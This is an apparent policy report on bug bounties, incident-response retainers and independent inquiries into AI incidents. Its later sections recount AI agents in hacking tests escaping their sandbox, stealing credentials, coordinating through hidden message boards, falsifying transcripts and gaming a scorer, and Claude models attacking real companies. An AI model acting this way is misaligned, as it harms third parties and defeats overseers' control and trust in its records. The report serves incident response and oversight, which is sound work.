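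A reproducer shows that a behaviour is real, but not that it matters. Anthropic supplied one with each of its 45 findings, and curl still classed only five as vulnerabilities. A developer should therefore also ask submitters whom the behaviour could harm and under what realistic conditions. A person should write the answer, and two sentences should be enough.

People repeatedly suggested that curl charge a small entry fee. Stenberg preferred to end the bounty, because international payments are complicated, refunds and disputed charges create work, and a fee would deter some people with real findings. A refundable deposit has the same drawbacks, though honest researchers would usually get their money back.

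A deposit might still have worked at curl. The average reward was about $1,150, so a $50 deposit, lost if the report was rejected, would have made it unprofitable to submit a report that cost $5 to produce and had less than a 4.6% chance of acceptance. Most slop probably had a far lower chance than that, since careful researchers did much better than average.

Deposits also give the developer a financial reason to reject reports. The developer could remove this incentive by giving forfeited deposits to charity. It should also return the deposit when a report describes a real bug that falls short of a vulnerability, since otherwise 43% of the people reporting to curl would have lost money for reporting real bugs. Someone who has already sent a valid report shouldn't need to pay a deposit.

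**Reputation thresholds and submission limits.** HackerOne tracks researchers' records, but Stenberg found that its reputation system and settings weren't enough to keep bad reports out. In February he listed features he wanted in a reporting system, including a minimum account age and a limit on the rate of submissions.

A strict reputation threshold could deprive a developer of valuable reports, because much of the benefit of Google's 2024 reward increase came from a few very productive newcomers. Limiting how many reports a newcomer can have open at once is less restrictive. If the limit is two, newcomers have to choose their best two, and a report with a 0.1% chance of success is no longer worth including. They could get around the limit by opening more accounts, so it works better with a minimum account age.

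The limit should rise with a researcher's record. Otherwise it would delay reports from companies like Aisle, whose dozens of findings curl's maintainers welcomed. Stenberg applied a similar limit to Anthropic's 45 reports, passing them to his colleagues over several days to soften the impact. A report of a serious flaw with a working proof should be exempt, since delaying it could leave users exposed.

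**Automated triage.** Suppose a filter costs $2 per report and discards 80% of invalid reports and 10% of valid ones. Staff then spend $100 checking each remaining report. The table applies these figures to 1,000 reports at each of curl's two rates of valid reports.

| | 5% valid | 15% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without the filter | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reports left for staff | 235 | 305 |
| Cost with the filter | $25,500 | $32,500 |
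| Valid reports lost | 5 | 15 |
| Money saved per valid report lost | $14,900 | $4,500 |

The same filter is much more useful when most reports are false. As submitters' tools improve and fewer reports are false, it discards more real flaws and saves less work. A developer should have staff read a random sample of the discarded reports, because otherwise it will never learn what it has missed.

A filter can run a reproducer and compare a report with earlier ones, which helps because people using similar tools now send curl very detailed duplicates. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability is harder. Stenberg finds that AI tools are bad at this, although he says the same of human reporters.

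**Programs can pay for repairs.** The Internet Bug Bounty spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs, and HackerOne said this balance needed to change, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The argument is sound if AI has made flaws easy to find but left them hard to fix. Google also suggested its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to open-source code, as an alternative during the pause.

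Proposed fixes can also arrive in bulk, and someone has to check them. A few of the fixes Anthropic proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. Asking for fixes is also of limited use for a commercial AI product, because outsiders can't see the code or retrain the model. They could still supply tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards.

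Ending rewards removes the profit from a report that costs $5 to produce, but it also removes a major reason to spend weeks looking for a serious flaw. It doesn't deter people who want publicity or credit for finding a vulnerability. Curl received more reports without a bounty than it had with one, so a developer that stops paying may still need most of the other remedies.

### When the extra reports are real

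Filters don't help when too many reports describe real flaws. A developer can temporarily reduce the number of incoming reports, share the work or hire more people, and curl has tried the first two.

In July 2026 curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers rested and returned to work they enjoyed. He knew of only one report that someone sent him anyway, and he ignored it. But by October he described all the key maintainers as overloaded. It would also be hard to know whether anyone had exploited a flaw that a researcher would otherwise have reported in July. Most companies with paid staff and live customer data could not justify a month without reports.

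Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and repair them. Only the more serious ones go privately to HackerOne. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so most of the work is now open to volunteers. Attackers can also read about these flaws, sometimes weeks before users receive the fix, which Stenberg accepted as an unfortunate drawback. An AI developer couldn't do the same with a jailbreak for biological weapons, though it might with a bug in a free coding tool.

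The most direct remedy is to fund more staff. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged $12.5 million in March to two open-source security initiatives, partly to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports, according to ITPro. Stenberg wanted companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers. He thought the July pause might prompt a few to sign up, but none did.

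An AI company with billions of dollars in revenue has less excuse for turning reports away. If reports of real flaws arrive faster than its engineers can repair them, it should hire more engineers first, because the flaws remain whether or not anyone reports them. It can also run the same AI tools on its own products before release, so that it won't have to pay several outsiders to report the flaws its staff find.

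Requiring a working proof and limiting how many reports each newcomer can have open are good first steps against false reports. Both cost the developer little, and neither requires researchers to risk money. Automated triage makes sense once the developer has enough past reports to test a filter on. I would require deposits only after these measures have failed.

### Whether safety flaws face the same problem

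Safety bounties face the same incentives. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's bounties, but the figure covers all of Bugcrowd's clients, so it doesn't show how many false safety reports OpenAI received.

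Triage probably costs more for a safety flaw, because staff may have to repeat an attack dozens of times and then ask an expert whether the result is dangerous. If this costs $400 per report and 5% of reports are valid, the developer spends $8,000 to find each valid one, which is more than the $7,500 maximum reported for OpenAI's safety bounty.

But an AI developer can catch an invented report more easily than curl can, because it runs the model itself. As long as the report form asks for the conversation's ID and the developer still has the log, it can check what the model wrote and reject the report if the exchange never took place. It can also have a program repeat the prompts a hundred times overnight.

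Reports of working jailbreaks could be a bigger nuisance than invented ones. A program can rewrite a successful role-play prompt a thousand times, and hundreds of the versions may work. A reproducibility rule wouldn't stop these submissions because the jailbreaks do work, and a deposit would do little because the submitter expects to get it back. The developer has to pay once for the underlying method and treat the variants as supporting evidence. Submission limits also help because they give researchers a reason to group the variants themselves.

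Volume matters much less if the developer can define success in advance. In the 2025 Gray Swan contest, automated judges handled about 1.8 million attempts, far more than any triage team could read. Entrants may learn to fool the judge, as participants in Anthropic's 2024 campaign did, but the organisers can correct the grading and rerun it. No such automatic test exists for a category as broad as "potentially harmful" agent behaviour, so a developer that accepts these reports needs more staff time for each one.

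Deposits work particularly badly for reports of safety flaws. A working attack can fail a reproducibility test by chance, so an honest researcher could lose her deposit. A user whose agent deleted his tax records is also unlikely to pay a $50 deposit to report it.

Google sends content reports to the unpaid product feedback tools that Kotsovinos and Flynn described, so it doesn't pay for false ones. People therefore have no financial reason to make up reports, but they also earn nothing for investigating a problem carefully. A developer could watch unpaid feedback for a pattern of complaints and then pay a few researchers to measure it.

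## Contracting for incident response before an incident

Some reports and alerts show that an AI system is already causing harm, and the developer then needs help within hours. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A retainer lets a developer agree on a price with investigators, check for conflicts of interest and sign a confidentiality agreement before an incident rather than during one.

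No AI developer appears to have published an incident-response retainer, although some probably have one. The best-documented retainer is Capital One's. According to JD Supra, the bank paid the security firm Mandiant in January 2019 for 285 hours of incident response, under a general agreement they had signed in 2015.

### What a retainer buys

A client can prepay for a block of hours, as Capital One did, or pay a smaller standby fee that guarantees help and then pay for each hour it uses. Either way, the contract fixes an hourly rate and a response time. It also needs to define what counts as a response, because a response within "four hours" might mean a phone call, an investigator logging in or a team arriving at the office.

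The contract should also name the lead investigator and a deputy. Otherwise the developer may interview the firm's best people but get whoever is available when an incident happens. Unused hours may expire, carry over to the next year or go toward other work. Practice incidents are a good use of these hours, since investigators learn where the developer keeps its logs before a real incident.

Prepaid hours don't last long in a serious incident. Eight investigators working 12-hour days would use 285 hours in about three days. When Capital One's prepaid hours ran out, its cybersecurity team and then its legal department paid for the remaining work, according to JD Supra.

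The costs below are illustrative, not quotations from any firm. They are based on a serious incident taking 600 hours and the developer having a 20% chance of one such incident each year, with no chance of a second that year.

| | Prepaid hours | Standby fee | No contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annual payment | $90,000 for 200 hours | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Hourly rate | $450 | $550 | $700 |
| Cost of a quiet year | $90,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
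| Cost of a year with an incident | $270,000 | $350,000 | $420,000 |
| Average annual cost | $126,000 | $86,000 | $84,000 |

On these figures, a standby contract costs only $2,000 a year more on average than having no contract, and it provides a guaranteed start. Prepaying is cheaper than standby only if the chance of an incident is above 47%, or if the developer gets at least $50,000 of value from the 200 unused hours in a year without an incident.

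### What an AI incident adds

An ordinary incident-response firm finds an intruder, shuts them out and restores the systems. In an AI incident, the threat may be the developer's own model, running on the developer's computers with the developer's permission. A retainer that takes effect only after "unauthorised access by a third party" might not cover such an incident.

The model may also do a lot of damage before an outside firm can start. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. At 14:43 the company's agents stole credentials and read 956 stored secrets. By 15:59 they had full control of a machine in its cloud. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. A firm with a four-hour response time, called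 immediately, would have started at 16:03, after the agents had control of the machine. Someone on duty at the developer therefore needs the authority to stop a run without waiting for outside help.

Stopping the damage can also destroy evidence. The agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, and responders rebuilt the store, clearing the messages as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. OpenAI later described messages from May, so some record survived. Even so, a contract should require a copy of a system before anyone rebuilds it.

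On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had saved from an outside account the agents were using. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. The two companies then realised they might be investigating the same incident.

Developers also have to keep logs for months. The agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April, 90 days before the alert, so a developer that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the records of that file and of the first message, from 12 May. Three sources told Reuters that OpenAI and outside experts were examining logs from earlier in the year, and two said the company had found other escapes (*OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment*, 2026).

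Investigators can use network logs to see how a model got out, but they need transcripts and the tests themselves to explain why it tried. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking test, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. An investigator who saw only network traffic could not have found that the agents turned to theft mainly when they were stuck. OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training, where models had earned rewards after probing systems they weren't meant to touch.

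The investigator needs all the transcripts, including the ones nobody flagged. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems. An outsider who received only those six could not check whether Anthropic had missed any others.

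Investigators can rerun a model under changed conditions, which they can't do with a human intruder. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company was repeating runs with targeted changes to the environment. Such tests need the exact version of the model and a more secure sandbox than the one it escaped from. OpenAI was right to lock its model's parameters in restricted storage, since deleting them would have made reruns impossible.

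Helping victims may take more work than a developer expects. Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI (2026) said it gave Hugging Face's staff access to its models for defensive work and contributed to their review of the incident.

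### A checklist for the contract

The times and quantities here are suggestions, which a small developer might relax.

| Subject | Term to agree |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer's duty officer can call the firm about any suspected harmful or unauthorised action by a model, before anyone confirms a breach. |
| Response | An investigator calls back within 30 minutes and starts remote work within four hours, including at weekends. |
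| Authority to stop | The duty officer can pause any training, test or agent run without approval. The firm can recommend a pause and records the decision. |
| Preservation | Staff copy disks, logs and messages before rebuilding anything. The developer keeps logs for at least 12 months, where its models cannot alter them. |
| Transcripts | The firm can search all of the affected model's runs, including prompts, recorded reasoning and actions. |
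| Training and test environments | The firm can read the tasks, the grading code and the record of what earned rewards. |
| Reruns | The developer keeps the exact model and supplies supervised runs in a sealed environment. |
| Communications | Both sides have phones and accounts that do not depend on the developer's network. |
| Affected third parties | The firm can exchange technical evidence with victims' investigators. The developer sets aside money and staff to find and help victims. |
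| Suppliers and testers | Their own contracts oblige them to preserve logs and answer the firm's questions. |
| Conflicts | The firm discloses any work on the affected systems. The developer has a second firm on standby. |
| Report | The firm writes a factual timeline and a list of repairs, with hours reserved for this work. |

Separate communication channels matter because a capable agent may be reading the usual ones. OpenAI's agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform.

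### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI announced on 26 August 2026 that it would expand its AI Safety Incident Response Plan with a procedure for misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. The procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected parties or approve a restart. The behaviours OpenAI listed include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which would be good triggers for an incident-response retainer.

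Much of this was still in development in August, but the alerts were already working. OpenAI had connected programs that monitor its models' reasoning to a system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If that rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff had treated the alert as severe, the runs would have stopped by about 13:00, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alert came from a different kind of monitoring.

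OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this behaviour after the incident, so they may do worse on an incident that looks different.

Faster alarms also don't fix an earlier failure. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. Clear escalation rules could help, provided that staff recognise what they are seeing. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left open what standards and governance the industry should adopt.

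In its description of the new procedure, OpenAI doesn't say when staff should call an outside firm. In the July incident it used experts "retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike, a large security company. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, separately examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI had also hired an unnamed forensics firm after an earlier attack that reached two employees' devices, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. OpenAI's accounts of the July incident give no fees or response times and don't show whether CrowdStrike was already on retainer.

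### How the payment affects the report

Experts who assist a company's lawyers may be able to keep their findings out of court. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. One exception, called work-product protection, covers documents a party prepares because it expects litigation. Capital One tried to use this exception and failed, partly because of its retainer.

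On 19 July 2019 Capital One confirmed a breach that had exposed the data of 106 million applicants. It hired outside lawyers the next day, and they signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The law firm Traub Lieberman explains that the work and terms were the same as before, except that the lawyers would direct Mandiant and receive its report. Customers later sued and asked for the report.

In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over. The bank had not shown that Mandiant's work would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit. Willkie (2020), another law firm, lists four factors that counted against the bank:

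- It had a long-standing relationship with Mandiant.
- Mandiant provided identical services under the old contract and the lawyers' new one.
- The bank had recorded the retainer as a "business-critical" expense and not a legal one.
- The report mattered for business and regulatory purposes, as its wide distribution showed.

A district judge upheld the order on 25 June 2020, according to National Law Review. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* reports that the magistrate judge had also found that putting the work "under the direction of Counsel" did not change its business purpose. Simply routing an existing retainer through a lawyer is therefore unlikely to protect a report.

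Other courts need not follow this ruling, and results have varied. Byte Back (2020) noted that Mandiant's report on an earlier breach at the credit bureau Experian was protected, and that the Capital One court distinguished that case from its own. According to JD Supra, courts have since increasingly ordered companies to produce such reports when the work resembled what the firm was already doing or when many people received the reports.

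A developer could improve its chances by having lawyers hire a different firm after an incident, paying it from the legal budget and showing the report to very few people. But a new firm would have to learn the systems during the emergency, and engineers who can't read the report may not repair the right things. The law firm Faegre Drinker argued that the ruling discourages companies from using forensic firms for planning and prevention, which are much of the reason to have a retainer.

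An AI developer does better to assume that outsiders will eventually read the technical report, and to plan for two documents. The response firm can write a factual account for engineers, affected parties and regulators, while the lawyers write a separate memo on liability for a few executives. The developer gives up some legal protection this way, but it may have to publish most of the facts anyway, as OpenAI did.

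A fixed block of hours can also weaken a report because writing comes last and is the easiest work to cut when the hours run out. In the 600-hour example, reserving 60 hours for the report would cost $27,000 at the prepaid rate.

### What lawyers and insurers keep off paper

Companies that suspect a breach often call a lawyer first, and the lawyer then coordinates everyone else, according to *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022). It was not yet entirely clear how much the lawyers' concern for confidentiality changed investigations. The researchers and their colleagues later interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

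The interviews suggest that the effect is large. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawyers directing a response often advised investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report, and restricted access to anything the investigators did write. The extra contracts and communication rules also slowed the work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) concludes that lawyers' efforts to preserve confidentiality may harm their clients' long-term security.

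Insurers influence the choice of response firm by deciding whom they will pay. Woods and colleagues found that cyber insurance sends work to a small number of response firms, pushes down their fees and puts lawyers in charge of the investigators. An AI developer should ask its insurer to approve its chosen firm before an incident, because the insurer's usual firms may be good at tracing stolen passwords but have nobody who can interpret a model's transcripts.

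The interviews show how these pressures work but not how often they spoil an investigation. They also took place between 2020 and 2022, before incidents like OpenAI's. The problem could be worse for AI. A missing list of repairs usually affects one network, but failing to explain why a model misbehaved may affect every later model trained the same way.

The researchers suggested stronger confidentiality protection for incident-response work and new duties to collect and share forensic evidence, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Companies would then have less reason to avoid written reports, and others could learn from the breach. A developer's contract can adopt part of this proposal by requiring a written timeline and list of repairs, even if the developer's lawyers would prefer a phone call.

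### When a tester helped cause the incident

The firm that ran a failed test may know the most about it. Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests unreleased models for AI developers. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during Irregular's tests. The models were supposed to be in a closed simulation, but the test machines had internet access.

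In one test, Irregular gave its fictional target company a name that matched a real web address. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. It carried out its review "in collaboration with Irregular", which was also investigating itself. Some cooperation was unavoidable because Irregular had built the test environment. But one of the main questions was which company had misunderstood the other about internet access, and each had an interest in the answer. Anthropic did say it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It also planned an outside review by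 METR, which was not complete by 31 August.

The two companies' accounts don't fully agree. Anthropic said each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario". Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the real web address, which affected several customers. An independent investigator could settle this by reading the configuration files and the messages between the companies.

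Irregular also had other clients to consider. It told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, according to OpenAI. On 7 August it declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Yet it had informed all four developers, including Google, in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Google was the last to disclose. Irregular said it had waited for its customers' statements before publishing its own account, out of respect for their processes. Vendors normally owe their clients confidentiality, but here it meant that the public learned of one fault in stages over about seven weeks.

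Outside experts criticised Irregular's account. Irregular said it had no evidence that a customer's systems had been breached, but its customers were AI developers and the victims were other companies. Woodward, a professor quoted by The Record, thought the statement was probably true as intended but could mislead because of where it appeared. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure but disclosed few technical details, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Time pressure is a plausible cause, since Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Customers are partly responsible for that pressure, and a tester and customer reviewing an incident together might be slow to point this out.

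Firms with a conflict of interest are hard to avoid because so few firms have the skills. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that CNBC named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among the few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests on AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular while they investigated. A developer could pair a conventional forensics firm with a model specialist that had no part in the failed test. The firm that ran the test would hand over its logs and answer questions, but would have no say in the findings.

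The same rule should apply to security contractors. SpecterOps, which OpenAI hired to simulate attacks on its systems, would be a poor choice to investigate a breach if it had tested the network and missed the weakness a model used. A firm that sold the developer its monitoring software would have a similar problem if the software had failed to raise an alert.

Developers need to put these duties in their contracts with testers as well as in the retainer. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep hacking tests offline by default, check the environment before every run, state clearly what the model may attack, and monitor it in real time. These measures are sensible, but they cover only prevention and detection. A testing contract should also require the tester to report a suspected escape within 24 hours, keep its logs for a year, and give an outside investigator the transcripts. It should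 allow the tester to warn other clients that use the same environment. Irregular itself recommended agreeing in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts.

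## Bringing in independent investigators after an incident

A response firm works for the developer, and a tester that helped cause an incident has its own reputation to protect, so the public has limited reason to trust either one's account. An independent investigation can be more convincing, as long as its terms let the investigators reach and publish their own conclusions.

The best-documented example is the inquiry into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

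### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, as OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to The Indian Express, they could study the agents' logs only there.

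METR has a standing policy of not taking payment for such assessments, so OpenAI paid no fee. It did give the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate, to analyse the logs.

The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, and how their reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself contributed to the behaviour.

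OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators state at the start of the published report that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The exceptions include some context on how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' recorded reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others.

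OpenAI sent four rounds of comments or redactions between 2 and 24 August. Its feedback led the investigators to correct errors and change some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Both sides published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI had read drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's.

### What the investigators found

The inquiry changed the explanation of why the attack happened. In July, OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fake a pass on tasks that were often impossible. The agents treated a check for cheating as a risk, although OpenAI had never switched it on.

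About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

The agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers. Still, an investigator can no longer assume that a model's transcript accurately records what it did.

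The investigators would have missed much of this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. OpenAI first gave them about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages between agents and tried to find who wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could identify the author of only three of those. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

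For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their test and found a likely author for 99 of 100 messages. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages with missing authors could be almost 5%, but it is very unlikely to be 10%. The investigators discovered the falsified entries only on this visit. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team learned on the last day about the complex way the agents organised themselves.

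### Limits the investigators named

Some messages had travelled by other routes, and many transcripts were missing short stretches of activity. OpenAI had also copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter them. The investigators thought significant tampering was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

The investigators considered their reliance on AI a serious limitation. Most transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis, even though copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the agents' view of events. In one case it summarised a deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the attempt was malicious.

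Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they didn't have time to read and use much of the output from three of the 12 searches they ran on the full set of transcripts. A second model from another developer might have caught some of the first model's errors, since it would be less likely to share the same biases.

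OpenAI had locked away the research model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without rerunning the model, the investigators could describe what the agents had done but could not test what would have made them stop.

### Whether this was a real investigation

The terms excluded several questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how well the company investigated it or whether the planned repairs would succeed. They also did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed dates excluded the agents' use of message boards in May and their further intrusion into OpenAI's systems after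 13 July.

One of the strongest critics was Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, whose employee had taken part in the inquiry. He told The Indian Express that it covered a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's systems probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, said commercial secrecy was no excuse, because outside experts can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets.

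An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication. The spokesperson said the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that OpenAI would use what it learned to better support future investigations. The reply does not answer Shlegeris's objection to the scope, but OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice, give them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and, by the end, let them process data ten times faster.

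Wijk and colleagues also called the exercise an excellent precedent. They acknowledged feeling pressure because METR depends on good relationships with developers, and a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this concern had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

The critics are right about the inquiry's scope, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. The inquiry was a serious investigation of what the agents did during one week, but it did not investigate OpenAI itself, so it is not evidence that the company's safeguards or repairs are adequate.

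### Four sources of independence

An investigator's independence depends on who pays, what the investigator can access, who chooses the questions and who controls publication. The table shows how independent the OpenAI inquiry was in each respect.

| Source | What full independence requires | The OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer cannot reward or punish the investigator financially | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use |
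| Access | The investigator can obtain any relevant record, model or witness | OpenAI decided what to provide, though it supplied more on request |
| Choice of questions | The investigator can follow the evidence wherever it leads | Seven agreed questions and fixed dates |
| Control of publication | The developer cannot suppress or reword findings | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

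Refusing payment gives investigators financial independence, but not control over what they can examine or publish. It would not have let METR's investigators initially see more than the 80 transcripts OpenAI supplied, examine the events after 13 July, or publish the other 70 or so quotations.

Even the investigators' financial independence was incomplete, because they received free model use worth about four times what their labor would have cost. At the $450 an hour used in the earlier retainer example, three investigators working 12 hours a day for six days would have cost $97,200. METR can't pay salaries with the credits, so they are much less of a temptation than cash, but the developer still controls how much analysis the investigators can afford to do.

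Strength in one of the four sources also doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an investigator who has complete control of publication but sees only 30% of the records may confidently publish a mistake. An investigator who has every record but is limited to a fixed list of questions may find the most important fact and have no right to pursue it.

OpenAI's redaction right was potentially very broad, because almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public. The statement about redactions made this less of a problem, since readers would know if something important was missing, though they would have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

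### Who should pay

A longer investigation would cost much more. Three people working eight 40-hour weeks at $450 an hour would cost $432,000. If they used models at the same daily rate as the OpenAI inquiry, 40 working days would add about $2.7 million, for a total of roughly $3.1 million. By these rough estimates, computing could cost more than people, so an investigator that refuses free credits needs a rich funder.

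Having the developer pay the investigators directly is the quickest option to arrange, and it puts the cost on the company that caused the problem. The strongest objection is that a firm hoping for another contract has a reason to write a mild report. Paying the whole fee in advance prevents the developer from withholding payment over a harsh report, but the firm still has that reason.

Developers could instead pay into a pooled fund every year, and the fund's board would choose the investigator after an incident. This weakens the link between a developer and its investigator. But only a few companies build the most capable models, and all of them might prefer gentle findings. A large contributor could also threaten to leave after a critical report. A compulsory levy would stop contributors from leaving, but it would require a law.

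**Philanthropic funding** supports METR, which accepts no compensation from developers, although they supply access and model use, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate incidents. That could pay for about 23 investigations at $3.1 million each if METR spent it on nothing else. The strongest objection to this funding is that donors are not accountable to the public, and some may have investments in AI companies or firm views about them. An investigator should therefore publish the names of its major donors and their relevant interests.

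Insurers want to learn why an incident happened so that they can price the next policy and settle whether they owe money on the current one, but they have little interest in publishing the findings. Woods and colleagues found in interviews that cyber insurers already favour cheap investigations led by lawyers. An insurer-funded inquiry could easily produce a useful report that nobody else reads.

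A **public investigator** could work as in aviation, where government agencies investigate accidents and publish their findings without needing an airline's invitation. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, want a US federal body for serious AI incidents with the power to compel documents and testimony. They said no existing agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

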